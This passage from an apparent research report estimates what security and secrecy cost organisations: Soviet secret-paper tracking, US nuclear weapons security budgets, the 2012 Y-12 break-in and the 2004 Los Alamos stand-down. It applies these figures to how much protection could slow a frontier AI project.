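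The Soviet system tried to keep one named person responsible for each secret document at all times. According to Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* (2023), from 1922 every state enterprise and office had a secret department, staffed by Communist Party members under secret police supervision. His 2013 article describes how a document moved through the system.

A typist made a fixed number of copies and noted on the last page where each one would go, who was responsible for it and who had typed it. The sender and the recipient each entered the document in their own ledger. If a page was missing on arrival, the recipient called in colleagues to sign a statement, to avoid being blamed for the loss. In important offices, staff counted all their secret papers on the first of each month, and at least two officials had to certify the count. When a document was no longer needed, two or more officers signed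 a record that they had burned it.

Investigating a lost document could take years. In 1944 Stalin's war cabinet sent a factory manager a secret telegram, which a local party official held for him while he was away. Five years later someone asked where it was. The official said he had handed it over, but the manager swore he had never received it. Investigators spent two more years on the case and reported it to Stalin's chief of staff, but could not decide who was to blame.

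The ledgers and certificates were also secret, so staff had to log, count and eventually burn them. In June 1965 a section of the KGB, as the secret police was by then called, was handed over in Soviet Lithuania. The outgoing and incoming officers signed a six-page list of everything in the office, and because the list was secret, it would have to be included in the next one. The office held 1,400 pages of documents in files and 13 ledgers totalling 2,600 pages.

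Harrison compares all this to a tax on every transaction, with the unusual feature that collecting the tax used up all the revenue. Because the records were secret too, each new secret document cost more than the work of tracking that document alone. Suppose each page needs *r* pages of records, and each page of records needs *r* more. One original page then produces

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

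pages in total, and the share devoted to tracking is *r*. If *r* is 0.34, then 100 original pages grow to about 152. Of the extra 52, 34 track the originals and 18 track other records. The archive is not organized in a way that would let Harrison measure that split, so this only illustrates how the multiplication works.

### A third of the files

The value of 0.34 comes from the Lithuanian KGB's archive, much of which the Hoover Institution at Stanford University holds on microfilm. The archive is unusual because it has a digital catalogue that describes every file. Harrison excluded the case files on individual operations, which left 3,433 files about managing the organization, and sorted these by keywords in their descriptions. Of the 1,003 management files from 1954 to 1982, a fairly calm period, 34% existed to keep track of secrets. The next largest category, police work, made up 20%.

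The share was only 8% up to 1953, when most files dealt with armed resistance to Soviet rule. It was 71% from 1983, mainly because 249 ledgers happened to survive from 1984 and 1985. In earlier years the archive typically kept two. Staff had presumably burned the rest, which is why Harrison thinks 34% may be too low. But they also burned other kinds of file, in unknown proportions.

Harrison is cautious about applying the figure to other Soviet offices. The KGB enforced the same rules everywhere, but a ministry that made shoes or films presumably had fewer secrets to track. In *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017), he also questions whether a third of the files means a third of office time. An inventory that took a day to compile and a report on a dissident that took months could each end up as one file.

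The comparison with democracies is weaker. Harrison estimated that in 2010 the main US departments handling secrets spent $5.7 billion on protecting classified information, equal to 3.1% of a $184.6 billion bill, largely for military pay. He concludes that the Soviet burden was about ten times as heavy. But the $184.6 billion includes the pay of soldiers who handle little paper, while the Soviet share is measured against paperwork alone. The $5.7 billion also leaves out most of the time that ordinary staff lose to the rules. Both make the American share look smaller. Harrison concedes that this benchmark is not completely satisfactory, and the Soviet burden could well have been heavier without being ten times as heavy.

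### Why Soviet rulers put up with it

Secrecy required officials to track documents, and it also made them afraid to work with each other. Harrison (2012), in *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs*, looked at what happened after a new law in June 1947 raised the penalties for disclosing or losing secrets through carelessness. The government followed the law with 47 pages of top secret instructions, which officials cleared only for "secret" papers had to follow but could not read.

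The Gulag, which ran the labour camps, put the location of its camps first on its new list of secrets. The camps still had to deal with the outside world, and it became increasingly hard to do so without revealing where they were. Officials spent months and then years working around the problem. In August 1948 the Interior Ministry even refused to confirm the number of prisoners and guards to the Finance Ministry, which was preparing the budget to pay for them. *Secret Leviathan* describes business slowing down across the bureaucracy before it recovered. This evidence is closer to the slowdown in an AI project than the file count is, because it shows people doing their main jobs worse. But it consists of letters and memos, and Harrison doesn't estimate the slowdown as a percentage.

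Harrison argues that Soviet rulers accepted this loss of capacity because secrecy helped keep them in power by freeing them from public scrutiny and making it harder for subordinates to conspire. He infers that they must have valued the security at least as much as the capacity they gave up. That inference is safe only if they knew how much they were giving up, and they may not have. By 1974, secrecy kept most members of the Politburo, the country's top leadership, from seeing the defence budget. That year, KGB officials in Lithuania warned that secret paperwork was growing and called on their units to cut it, but Harrison found no sign that the warning had any effect.

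In a review of *Secret Leviathan*, the economist Anders Åslund (2023) accepts that excessive secrecy was very damaging. His one significant objection is to the book's claim that a little secrecy makes a state more capable by keeping out "opportunists and troublemakers". He says the book doesn't substantiate this, and points out that the Nordic countries have been extremely open since the 18th century and, in his view, have the most capable governments in the world. The objection is fair, but it matters less for a project with something specific to protect, since even very open governments keep some military secrets.

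### Turning the figures into a slowdown

The patent results cannot go into the slowdown formula because the fall of 12.9 percentage points in the chance of a citation measures what other inventors did. The owner of a secret patent could still use the invention. Gross points out that some established firms may even gain from secrecy if it holds back their rivals. Lost diffusion would slow an AI company that stopped publishing only if the company depended on outsiders to improve its ideas, or if its own teams became as isolated from each other as separate firms. The study shows that such losses are possible, but not how large they would be inside one organization.

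The Soviet figure is a share of paperwork time, so it must be converted to a share of all working time before it goes into the formula. If staff spend a fraction *p* of their time on paperwork, and 34% of that goes on tracking secrets, they lose 0.34*p* of their working time. The table applies this to a project that would otherwise take 24 months, using invented values of *p*.

| Time spent on paperwork | Time lost to tracking secrets | Project length (months) |
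|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 36.4 |
| 50% | 17% | 28.9 |
| 20% | 6.8% | 25.8 |

Some of that time belonged to staff whose whole job was secrecy, and they should count in the direct security share instead.

The top row is almost certainly too high, even for the KGB. In 1973 about 1.3 million secret items went in and out of its Lithuanian offices, or roughly 1,000 per employee. Tracking them would take up a third of a 2,000-hour working year only if each item needed about 40 minutes. Harrison says logging an item normally took minutes. Monthly counts, searches for lost papers and documents that never left the building would add time, but probably not enough to bring the average to 40 minutes.

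An AI project could also avoid much of this work, because a computer can automatically record who opens a file. The project would still need people to approve access and investigate alarms.

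## Guarding the US nuclear weapons complex since 2001

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that makes American nuclear weapons, publishes a security budget every year. It oversees the contractor-run laboratories and factories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, including Los Alamos and the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Historians have had to piece together what secrecy cost the Manhattan Project and the Soviet secret police. The NNSA's accounts make it possible to calculate security's share of spending directly, with very little guessing, but they don't show how much security slows the work.

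### What NNSA protects, and how

The guards protect finished warheads, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that go into them, and the designs. The strictest rules cover Category I material, which means assembled weapons and the amounts and forms of plutonium or uranium that are most useful for a bomb. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Security* (2004) explains that intruders might steal material, build a crude bomb on the spot and set it off, or scatter radioactive material. Catching intruders on their way out would not prevent the last two, so the guards have to keep them from reaching the material at all.

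The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains the department's budget request to Congress, breaks down the cost. The figures here are for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026), which ended on 30 September 2026.

| Protection | What the money buys | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Guard forces | More than 2,200 armed officers, with weapons, vehicles and training | 666 |
| Physical systems | Barriers, sensors, cameras, access control, defences against drones | 235 |
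| Planning | Site security plans, vulnerability assessments, tests | 123 |
| Information security | Classification guidance, searches for listening devices, control of secret papers | 80 |
| Personnel security | Clearances, badges, checks on visitors | 77 |
| Material accounting | Measuring and counting nuclear material | 64 |
| Secure transport | Armoured trailers, escort vehicles, federal agents | 449 |
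| Cybersecurity | Network monitoring, local security staff, mock attacks | 357 |

Everything above secure transport belongs to the Defense Nuclear Security program, which spends 53% of its money on guards. That is about $300,000 a year per guard, including equipment and training. The number of guards is equal to 3.7% of the roughly 60,000 people they protect. The Manhattan Project's entire security staff was between 1.5% and 5.9% of its workforce.

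The transport program moves weapons and materials between sites in modified tractor-trailers escorted by armed agents. The department says the program has not lost any cargo since it began in 1974. It is now developing a new trailer at a total cost of about $1.9 billion, and expects to finish the first production unit in FY2029.

### Security's share of the budget

Security spending is most naturally measured as a share of Weapons Activities, the account that pays for designing, making and maintaining warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts that account at $20,378 million for FY2026. Of that, $1,245 million, or 6.1%, went to Defense Nuclear Security. Adding $449 million for transport and $688 million for IT and cybersecurity brings the share to 11.7%.

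That second figure is too high, because much of the IT money has little to do with security. In the department's breakdown, $357 million goes to cybersecurity and $331 million to information technology, which includes cloud services and video conferencing. Without the information technology money, the share is 10.1%.

The FY2026 total also omits $3,885 million that a 2025 tax and spending law gave Weapons Activities, most of which NNSA planned to commit during FY2026. None of it went to the security, transport or IT lines, so counting it lowers each line's share of the total.

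| Cumulative share of Weapons Activities | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2026 with the extra money | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Security | 5.6% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Plus secure transport | 7.5% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Plus cybersecurity | 9.2% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Plus other IT | 10.6% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| Total budget ($ million) | 19,293 | 20,378 | 24,263 | 27,441 |

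The best estimate of the direct share is 8.5 to 10%, from the row that includes cybersecurity but not other IT. That row still includes some ordinary costs, such as trucking, but it leaves out Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, a program that tries to stop anyone from subverting the weapons or the equipment used to design, build and test them. The budget counts this protection against sabotage as part of managing the stockpile. The department's site-by-site figures for the program add up to about $117 million in FY2026, or another 0.6%.

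The cost of security is harder to find in the budget when it is part of a building's design. Y-12 is replacing an old uranium plant that does not meet modern standards for construction, nuclear safety or security. The new plant will cost $10.35 billion, and the budget does not separate the cost of security from the cost of safety. If security accounted for even 5% of the total, it would cost more than $500 million that does not appear in the security budget.

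The FY2027 request would increase Weapons Activities by 35% but Defense Nuclear Security by only 5%. The fence around a warhead plant costs about the same whether the plant is busy or idle, so security's share of the budget should fall when a program grows quickly. The same would probably happen in an AI project that bought more computers for a site it already guarded. Cybersecurity spending follows this pattern less closely, and NNSA is requesting 26% more for it, partly because its sites are growing.

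Congress may not provide that much. It had not passed a final FY2027 appropriation by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give NNSA $27.07 billion, $5.73 billion less than NNSA requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November. A stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed extending it to 19 March 2027. Defense Nuclear Security received 4.9% of NNSA funding in FY2026. Its share would fall to 4.0% under the full request, but only to 4.8% if Congress adopted the House total and still gave the program everything it requested.

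### Why some sites cost more to guard

Some sites are far from the national average. The table compares Defense Nuclear Security spending at each main site with the Weapons Activities money that site received in FY2026. It omits about $181 million that headquarters and a central office in Albuquerque spent on security.

| Site | Main work | Security ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Underground experiments with nuclear material | 142 | 20.6% |
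| Pantex, Texas | Assembling and dismantling warheads | 180 | 15.4% |
| Y-12, Tennessee | Processing and storing uranium | 219 | 9.3% |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium; building a plutonium plant | 131 | 7.3% |
| Livermore, California | Weapon design | 101 | 4.4% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapon design; plutonium parts | 156 | 3.6% |
| Sandia, mainly New Mexico | Engineering of non-nuclear parts | 95 | 3.5% |
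| Kansas City, Missouri | Making non-nuclear parts | 40 | 2.6% |

Kansas City holds secrets but makes no nuclear parts, and it has the smallest security bill and the lowest share. Pantex, which handles complete warheads, spends a share six times as large. Physical material that someone could steal or set off seems to cost far more to guard than information, at least when guards are the main expense.

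Security's share of a site's budget also depends on what else the site is doing. Nevada's share is the highest because it has a guarded site and a fairly small budget. Los Alamos spends more on guards and fences than Nevada, but its share is lower because it also pays for a great deal of science and construction. Savannah River's share would be 18% without the $1,078 million it received to build the plutonium plant, and Y-12's would be 13% without the money for its new uranium plant.

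### How large an attack to prepare for

The department bases its security requirements on its design basis threat, a classified document that describes the size and abilities of the terrorist force a site must be able to defeat. (Commercial reactors have a separate one.) Contractors then provide enough guards and equipment to stop that force, and test their plans with computer models and mock battles.

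On 11 September 2001 the sites were still preparing for an attacking force described in 1999. Within hours they moved to a much higher state of alert. They inspected more vehicles, checked more badges, kept traffic further from sensitive buildings in case of truck bombs, and put more guards on duty with heavier weapons. GAO found that these measures cost each site between $18,000 and $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, mostly on overtime. If all nine sites GAO visited had spent $200,000 a week for a year, the total would have been about $94 million.

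The department's inspector general had earlier blamed overtime for fatigue, resignations and less training among the guards. GAO pointed out that most sites had never tested whether the extra measures worked, so the department couldn't know whether they improved protection or only made it more visible.

The department took almost two years to produce a new design basis threat. It was waiting for an intelligence estimate called the Postulated Threat, which arrived in January 2003, nine months late. Officials had argued over how large a terrorist force to expect and whether there would be enough money to defend against it. The department then had the same argument about the new design basis threat. In the meantime, sites only had to be able to defeat the force described in the 1999 version, which officials already regarded as obsolete.

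The department finished defining the new threat in May 2003. The attacking force was larger than in the old definition but in most cases still smaller than the intelligence estimate. Only sites and operations with actual weapons had to prepare for a force near the low end of that estimate. Other sites with Category I material could plan for a much smaller one. The department said its own experts had chosen the most credible near-term threats. They may have been right, but officials who worry about the cost of defeating a large force have a reason to judge a small one more credible. GAO's account doesn't establish that cost influenced the choice.

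The new rules told sites to protect themselves against chemical sabotage according to "industry standards", but GAO had reported two months earlier that no such standards existed.

The department had no official estimate of what it would cost to meet the larger threat, and its officials thought the figures that sites had supplied for the next budget were generally poor. GAO doubted that every site would meet the deadline at the end of FY2006. *Nuclear Security* (Nazzaro 2004), testimony by a GAO director, warned Congress that sites outside NNSA could also have trouble. The department issued a more demanding version of the threat in October 2004, after GAO had criticized the gap between the 2003 version and the intelligence estimate. In 2008 it replaced the 2004 version with the Graded Security Protection policy.

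### Spending over two decades

In FY2004, NNSA and the department's cleanup office together expected to spend nearly $900 million on physical security, or nearly $1.6 billion after adjusting for consumer prices. Defense Nuclear Security received $1.245 billion in FY2026. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that protection has become cheaper, because the FY2004 figure includes former weapons sites that the cleanup office was dismantling, such as Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford. Still, the figures suggest that the increase after 2001 did not start two decades of rapid growth.

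Transfers between offices can also look like growth. Defense Nuclear Security spending rose by $161 million between FY2025 and FY2026, and $121 million of that was at Savannah River, where security funding went from $10 million to $131 million. The site belonged to the cleanup office in 2004, so NNSA has probably taken over a cost that another office was already paying. Without Savannah River's security funding, Defense Nuclear Security's share of Weapons Activities would have been 5.6% in FY2025 and 5.5% in FY2026.

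The department expects the program to cost $1,413 million in FY2031, or 4.0% of NNSA's projected total, the same share as in the FY2027 request.

### Guarding fewer places

A site needs most of the same fences, sensors and guard shifts whether it has a little Category I material or a lot. The department can therefore save money by moving the material to fewer sites, and to fewer buildings within each site. In 2004 all three weapons design laboratories had Category I material. Sandia had removed its material by 2008 and Livermore by 2012, but Los Alamos kept its plutonium.

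Current security budgets give a rough idea of how much Livermore and Sandia saved by moving the material elsewhere. Los Alamos now spends about $55 million a year more on security than Livermore and about $61 million more than Sandia, though some of the difference is due to its larger size. Each laboratory could plausibly have saved tens of millions of dollars a year, but not hundreds of millions, since neither one's total security budget is much above $100 million even at today's prices. Against these savings, the department had to pay to move the material and make room for it elsewhere.

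At Y-12, consolidation meant building a fortified warehouse for enriched uranium. The contractor changed the plan from a building partly covered by earth to one above ground, arguing that this would be safer and cheaper. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, disagreed. Its executive director, Danielle Brian, told Congress in 2004 that the estimated cost had risen from $144 million to $253 million in three years (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian, Executive Director, on Nuclear Security*). She cited the inspector general's conclusion that the new design would cost more and weaken security.

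Y-12 has also been shrinking the area that needs the heaviest protection. One project to do this received $54 million in FY2025, equal to about a quarter of the site's annual security spending. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in FY2012 and received $219 million in FY2026, so its security spending has apparently stayed about level after inflation.

Consolidation puts more at stake in one place, so a failure there matters more. It is also less useful against the theft of information.

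### The Y-12 break-in

On 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists broke into Y-12. They cut through three fences, reached the new uranium warehouse, defaced it and beat on the wall with a hammer. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* says they sang and chanted for 20 minutes before a single guard arrived.

The alarms worked, but the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that an officer who checked the area with a movable camera did not notice the activists it showed at the fence. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who often came at night without notice. The first guard to drive over stayed in his vehicle to answer a call from his supervisor, and noticed the activists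 only when they walked up to surrender. He did not draw his weapon or stop them from taking things out of their backpacks.

A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. The department's rules required staff to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12, unlike Pantex, did not class its cameras as critical. When equipment broke, Y-12 could send a guard to look instead, and federal officials said they had no power to order repairs as long as it did so. This worked only if guards took alarms seriously, and a senior NNSA official thought false alarms had made them complacent.

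Contractors partly blamed a shortage of money. NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the warehouse before it finished the building in 2008. One official said the building was strong enough without the barrier, while others cited cost. In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for lower security spending because the site was getting smaller and had better technology. The guard contractor ended nightly patrols inside buildings, reduced roving patrols and announced it would cut 70 guards, a plan it cancelled after the break-in.

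These failures happened despite a security budget of at least $1 billion across the complex. More money might have paid for the barrier and the patrols, but it would not necessarily have made an officer look out of a window. Many of the failures could have been avoided at little cost. Within a day of the break-in, managers had decided that cameras were critical, and Y-12 had begun repairing all its critical equipment. One contractor ran the sensors and another ran the guards, so nobody below the federal government was responsible for making them work together.

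Before the break-in, NNSA officials considered Y-12 one of their best sites, mostly because of reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. An inspection two months earlier had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but inspectors examined only the alarm system. The DOE Office of Inspector General reports that during the follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of a test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it.

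The activists never got into the warehouse, and its walls might have held against a stronger force. They were also unarmed and wanted to be caught. A team like the one described in the design basis threat would have had the same uninterrupted minutes at the wall and better tools than a hammer.

### What better security would have cost

Y-12 was in the middle of a security upgrade when the activists arrived, and the upgrade may have made the break-in easier. The plant had hired no extra maintenance staff for it, so the people who should have been fixing broken cameras were installing new equipment. The plant had been planning the upgrade since 2004, although POGO describes it as a response to the break-in.

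DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that the site's security project finished on time and within budget, for more than $50 million, but did not meet the site's needs. NNSA had made only $80 million available, so Y-12 kept its old sensors and wiring and connected them to a more sensitive alarm system. False and nuisance alarms initially rose by nearly 25%, and over the 27 months from May 2012 they made up more than 35% of all alarms. Users had reported almost 200 problems before the system went live, 36 of them critical, but managers put off dealing with them and asked security officials not to raise them at daily project meetings.

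A review by the site estimated that fixing everything would cost about $300 million, or two years of its security spending at the time. NNSA replied that nobody knew the real cost. Spread over 20 years, $300 million would add 10% to annual security spending of $150 million. Twenty years may be optimistic, since the department already calls the alarm system "aging" and is paying to replace it.

The break-in also led federal officials to temporarily suspend the plant's nuclear operations (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). A plant loses about 2% of its annual output for each week it is shut down. At Y-12's current budget, five weeks of complete stoppage would waste about as much money as the site spends on security in a year, or seven weeks if the budget excludes the new uranium plant. The loss can be much larger, as it was when Los Alamos stopped most of its work in 2004 over security and safety lapses.

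## Work stoppages after security scandals at Los Alamos, 1999 to 2005

Los Alamos had three security scandals between 1999 and 2004, and after each one the people in charge made work there harder or stopped it. After the last, they suspended normal work in a stand-down that began in July 2004 and took more than ten months to lift completely. The laboratory and NNSA each estimated the cost of the stand-down, and although one estimate is three times the other, they are the closest thing the American weapons program has to a measurement of a slowdown.

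### The Wen Ho Lee case

In 1999 investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist at Los Alamos, of giving nuclear secrets to China, but they never proved it. Lee spent nine months in jail and then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. By then, the Department of Energy had tightened security for everyone. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson stopped work at the laboratories for two days of security training, about 0.8% of a 250-day working year. He also appointed a "security czar" and required polygraph tests for key staff.

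Some of the new rules set work back by more than two days. Baker and Hamilton, two former members of Congress, report in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000) that some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because nobody could leave the computer unattended.

The department also screened foreign visitors in advance, even for unclassified work. The effect is harder to judge. *Science and Security at Risk*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by former deputy defense secretary John Hamre, reports that foreign students rose from 16% of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories in 1996 to 19% in 2000. The crackdown had apparently not driven them away by then, but most of that period came before it started.

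### The missing hard drives

On 7 May 2000, members of a Los Alamos team that disables nuclear devices noticed two hard drives were missing from their vault. Each was the size of a deck of cards and held information that could help an enemy design a weapon. The rules required a report within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear about the missing drives until 1 June. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier in a room investigators had searched repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. Baker and Hamilton could not establish where the drives had been.

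Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) reports that the FBI sent nearly 60 agents and planned lie-detector tests for 85 people. Some weapon designers found their offices locked, and some took out second mortgages to pay lawyers. Baker and Hamilton concluded that the Lee case, the hard drives and a recent wildfire had "devastated morale and productivity" at the laboratory.

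They did not measure the lost productivity. Their evidence came largely from interviews and two group discussions with the staff closest to the investigation, who had the most reason to be upset. One employee said that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the laboratory's computing scientists in three years, but more than half of that period came before the Lee case became public. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) attributes the departures from the main computer-science group to better private-sector pay, though it also reports that more people were turning down jobs at the laboratory. Security probably made recruitment harder, but the size of the effect is unknown.

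Baker and Hamilton make a stronger case that harsh punishment weakened security itself. Staff who feared prosecution stopped talking to the officials responsible for finding weaknesses. One staff member said the department had encouraged people to report violations a few years earlier, then "started coming after us" when reports increased. An official told the Los Angeles Times that whoever had the drives had probably been too frightened to come forward. Baker and Hamilton recommended dropping the department's "zero tolerance" policy so that people could report mistakes safely.

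Richardson also asked Hamre to lead a wider review. Hamre's 19-member Commission on Science and Security reported in 2002 that the department's security spending had "no underlying rationale" and that the department did not consider how much security measures hindered science. Hamre writes that the department imposed security rules even on laboratories that did no classified work. The commission wanted the department to concentrate protection on its most sensitive work, use polygraphs sparingly for screening, and replace a paper-based system that burdened scientists and managers. According to the American Institute of Physics, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations.

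### The 2004 stand-down

On 7 July 2004, Los Alamos staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored the rules and then tried to cover up what happened. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with classified disks and drives on 15 July, and nearly all other work the next day.

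GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains how work resumed. Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities. They rated 341 as low risk, including office work and unclassified computing, and 25 as moderately hazardous. The 18 most hazardous included work with nuclear materials or classified disks. A low-risk activity could restart once supervisors had met each employee individually and everyone had finished the required reading and training. The others needed a self-assessment, a review by a board of senior managers, and approval from both Nanos and NNSA's local manager. Work with classified disks also needed approval from the department's second-in-command.

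| Date | Low risk resumed | Moderate risk resumed | High risk resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2004 | 75% | – | – |
| 18 August 2004 | 100% | – | – |
| 25 October 2004 | 100% | 83% | 21% |
| 16 December 2004 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| 3 February 2005 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 27 May 2005 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some urgent work continued throughout under special supervision, including preparations for a shipment to France. Stopping that work would have added $1 billion in costs and a delay of several years.

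The two missing disks had never existed. Someone had created inventory numbers for them, so the laboratory's own record-keeping led to the search. Employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* says the laboratory might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. The laboratory fired both employees.

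### Two estimates of the cost

The laboratory estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, and NNSA estimated that it cost no more than $370 million. Neither figure comes from timesheets, because tracking the time properly would have required over 4,000 new accounting codes, and the laboratory decided that setting them up would delay the restart. When NNSA later asked the laboratory to reconstruct three months of time charges, it said this would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million.

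GAO uses a hypothetical unit to show why the estimates differ. The unit spends $10,000 a day on labour, with 40% going to low-risk work, 50% to moderate-risk work and 10% to high-risk work. Under the laboratory's method, the daily loss falls to $6,000 once the low-risk work resumes and to $1,000 once the moderate-risk work resumes too. NNSA's method counts the full $10,000 until all work has resumed, because NNSA had no reliable way to check who was back at work. This difference in method accounts for about half the gap between the estimates. The rest is mostly overhead, such as management, which NNSA charged to the stand-down even after those services had resumed. If the laboratory had done the same, its estimate would have been about $155 million.

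The laboratory's operating costs in fiscal year 2004 were about $2 billion, which gives these shares:

| Estimate | Cost ($ million) | Share of one year's costs | Equivalent full stoppage (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 121 | 6.1% | 3.1 |
| Laboratory, with overhead | 155 | 7.8% | 4.0 |
| NNSA's upper limit | 370 | 18.5% | 9.6 |

The restart dates suggest that the true cost was closer to the laboratory's figures. If all 384 activities were the same size, and each restarted on the latest date the record allows, the average stoppage would be 4.8 weeks. The weapons activities that stayed closed longest were probably larger than average, which would raise the average stoppage. But some scientists did other useful work during the stoppage, such as writing papers or clearing a backlog of less urgent projects.

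Both estimates leave out the cost of fixing 3,047 less urgent problems after the restart and most of the cost to other sites. Sandia, for instance, could not build 300 planned weapon components, at $75,000 each, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. NNSA thought its upper limit was high enough to cover any later costs at Los Alamos.

### What happened to the programs

Program managers said that almost every major program had recovered by the end of September 2005. The only major weapons delivery date that changed was the completion of an X-ray machine for test implosions, which slipped by six months. The refurbishment of a Navy warhead passed its final design review three months late but kept its production date.

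Programs caught up partly by using the slack in their schedules. They dropped less important tests, left less time to analyse results, and planned to make 12 months' worth of plutonium parts in 10 months. Staff who ran weapon simulations worked overtime to make up for two lost months. The programs would have had little time to change a design if a test had gone badly. Managers said that the tests completed by late 2005 had gone as predicted, so the lack of time seems not to have caused problems. A project already working as fast as it could would have had no slack to use, so a stoppage would have delayed it by nearly the full time lost.

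The average also understates how long the most sensitive work stopped. By the same calculation from the restart dates, high-risk activities stayed closed for an average of up to 28 weeks, and low-risk ones for less than three. At a frontier AI project, training the newest model would presumably count as high-risk, since the people doing it work with the weights.

### Separating security from safety

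The accounts do not separate the cost of security from the cost of safety, but costs at other sites give a rough lower limit for security. On 23 July 2004, the department told every site with the most sensitive classified disks to stop using them until it had counted them all. The order concerned only security, and almost all the sites resumed using the disks within six weeks. The sites outside Los Alamos reported a total of $13.2 million in costs. Livermore's share was $4.7 million, or at most 0.3% of its annual operating costs. The same percentage of Los Alamos's operating costs would be about $6 million.

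That is almost certainly too low for Los Alamos. The other sites mainly counted the time they spent on inventories and training, and probably missed much of the work that had to wait. Los Alamos also did not reopen its last library of classified disks until late January 2005. Some delays were plainly due to security. Pantex finished two safety analyses late, one by about six months and the other by about three, mainly because nobody could access the information on the disks.

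Both safety and security problems contributed to the stand-down. The director closed the whole laboratory only after the laser accident, and GAO lists ten other safety incidents in the 15 months before it, including two in which workers were nearly killed. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a hearing record, NNSA describes safety as the greater problem. Still, one could charge the whole stand-down to security, because the missing disks may have turned a safety problem into a general shutdown. NNSA's local manager had already discussed closing individual facilities for safety improvements, but he and the laboratory had not agreed on a plan, and without the missing disks they might have settled for a smaller shutdown. Charging half to security, which is only a guess, would give 3 to 9% of one year's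 costs.

### A crackdown compared with steady protection

Los Alamos now spends $156 million a year on guards, fences and related protection. In today's money, the stand-down cost roughly $210 million to $650 million, or one to four years of that spending. If only half of that cost is attributed to security, the range is eight months to two years. A sudden crackdown can therefore cost as much as years of steady protection, but only the higher estimates support this conclusion.

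Spread over the six years from 1999 to 2004, the stand-down alone amounts to a slowdown of 1 to 3%. This includes losses from the safety part of the stand-down but excludes all losses from the first two scandals. The slowdown is small for an institution expected to operate for decades, but a two-year project that lost two months of classified computing, as the simulation staff did, could finish 8% later.

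### The case for stopping work

Nanos defended the stand-down at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2005. He thought management had failed anyone who misread a barcode in bad light. But the people in the disk case had known the rules and broken them, and he believed only a change of culture would fix that. He also argued that the laboratory was supposed to inspect itself and correct problems anyway, and that the stand-down did this all at once. If he was right, part of the $121 million paid for work that was overdue.

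Others agreed that he was right to act. Joe Barton, the Republican who chaired the committee overseeing the laboratory, called the stand-down necessary but blamed it on mismanagement. Bart Stupak, a Democrat, said some members had thought it "about time". NNSA called the stand-down's length reasonable and even efficient, but it had approved the restarts and so was partly judging its own work.

The laboratory found more than 3,400 problems, but NNSA acknowledged that earlier reviews had already identified many of them and that the laboratory had never fully carried out the plans to fix them. This supports Nanos's argument that ordinary management had failed, but it also means the laboratory did not need to stop work to discover those problems.

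The laboratory's culture changed only partly, at best. In March 2005, three workers repairing a tank were exposed to plutonium. NNSA told Congress that the accident would probably not have happened if staff had made all the fixes they had promised to make before restarting work. Some had signed off on fixes they had not made, just as employees in the disk case had signed for an inventory that nobody took. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). A later National Academies study, summarized by Lab Manager, found that security at the weapons laboratories had improved enough to need no special attention, but that the laboratories and NNSA still needed to rebuild trust.

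The clearest security gain was better control of classified disks and drives. During the stand-down, the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 of them and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 libraries run by specialists. Before the stand-down, it had already cut its holdings from over 80,000 to about 35,000 without closing, by moving information onto secure networks.

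## Commercial nuclear power plants after September 2001

A commercial nuclear power plant sells electricity, and its owner pays for the armed force that defends it. In that respect, it is more like an AI company than the government's weapons laboratories are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, decides how strong the force must be. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required a much stronger force, at the owners' expense.

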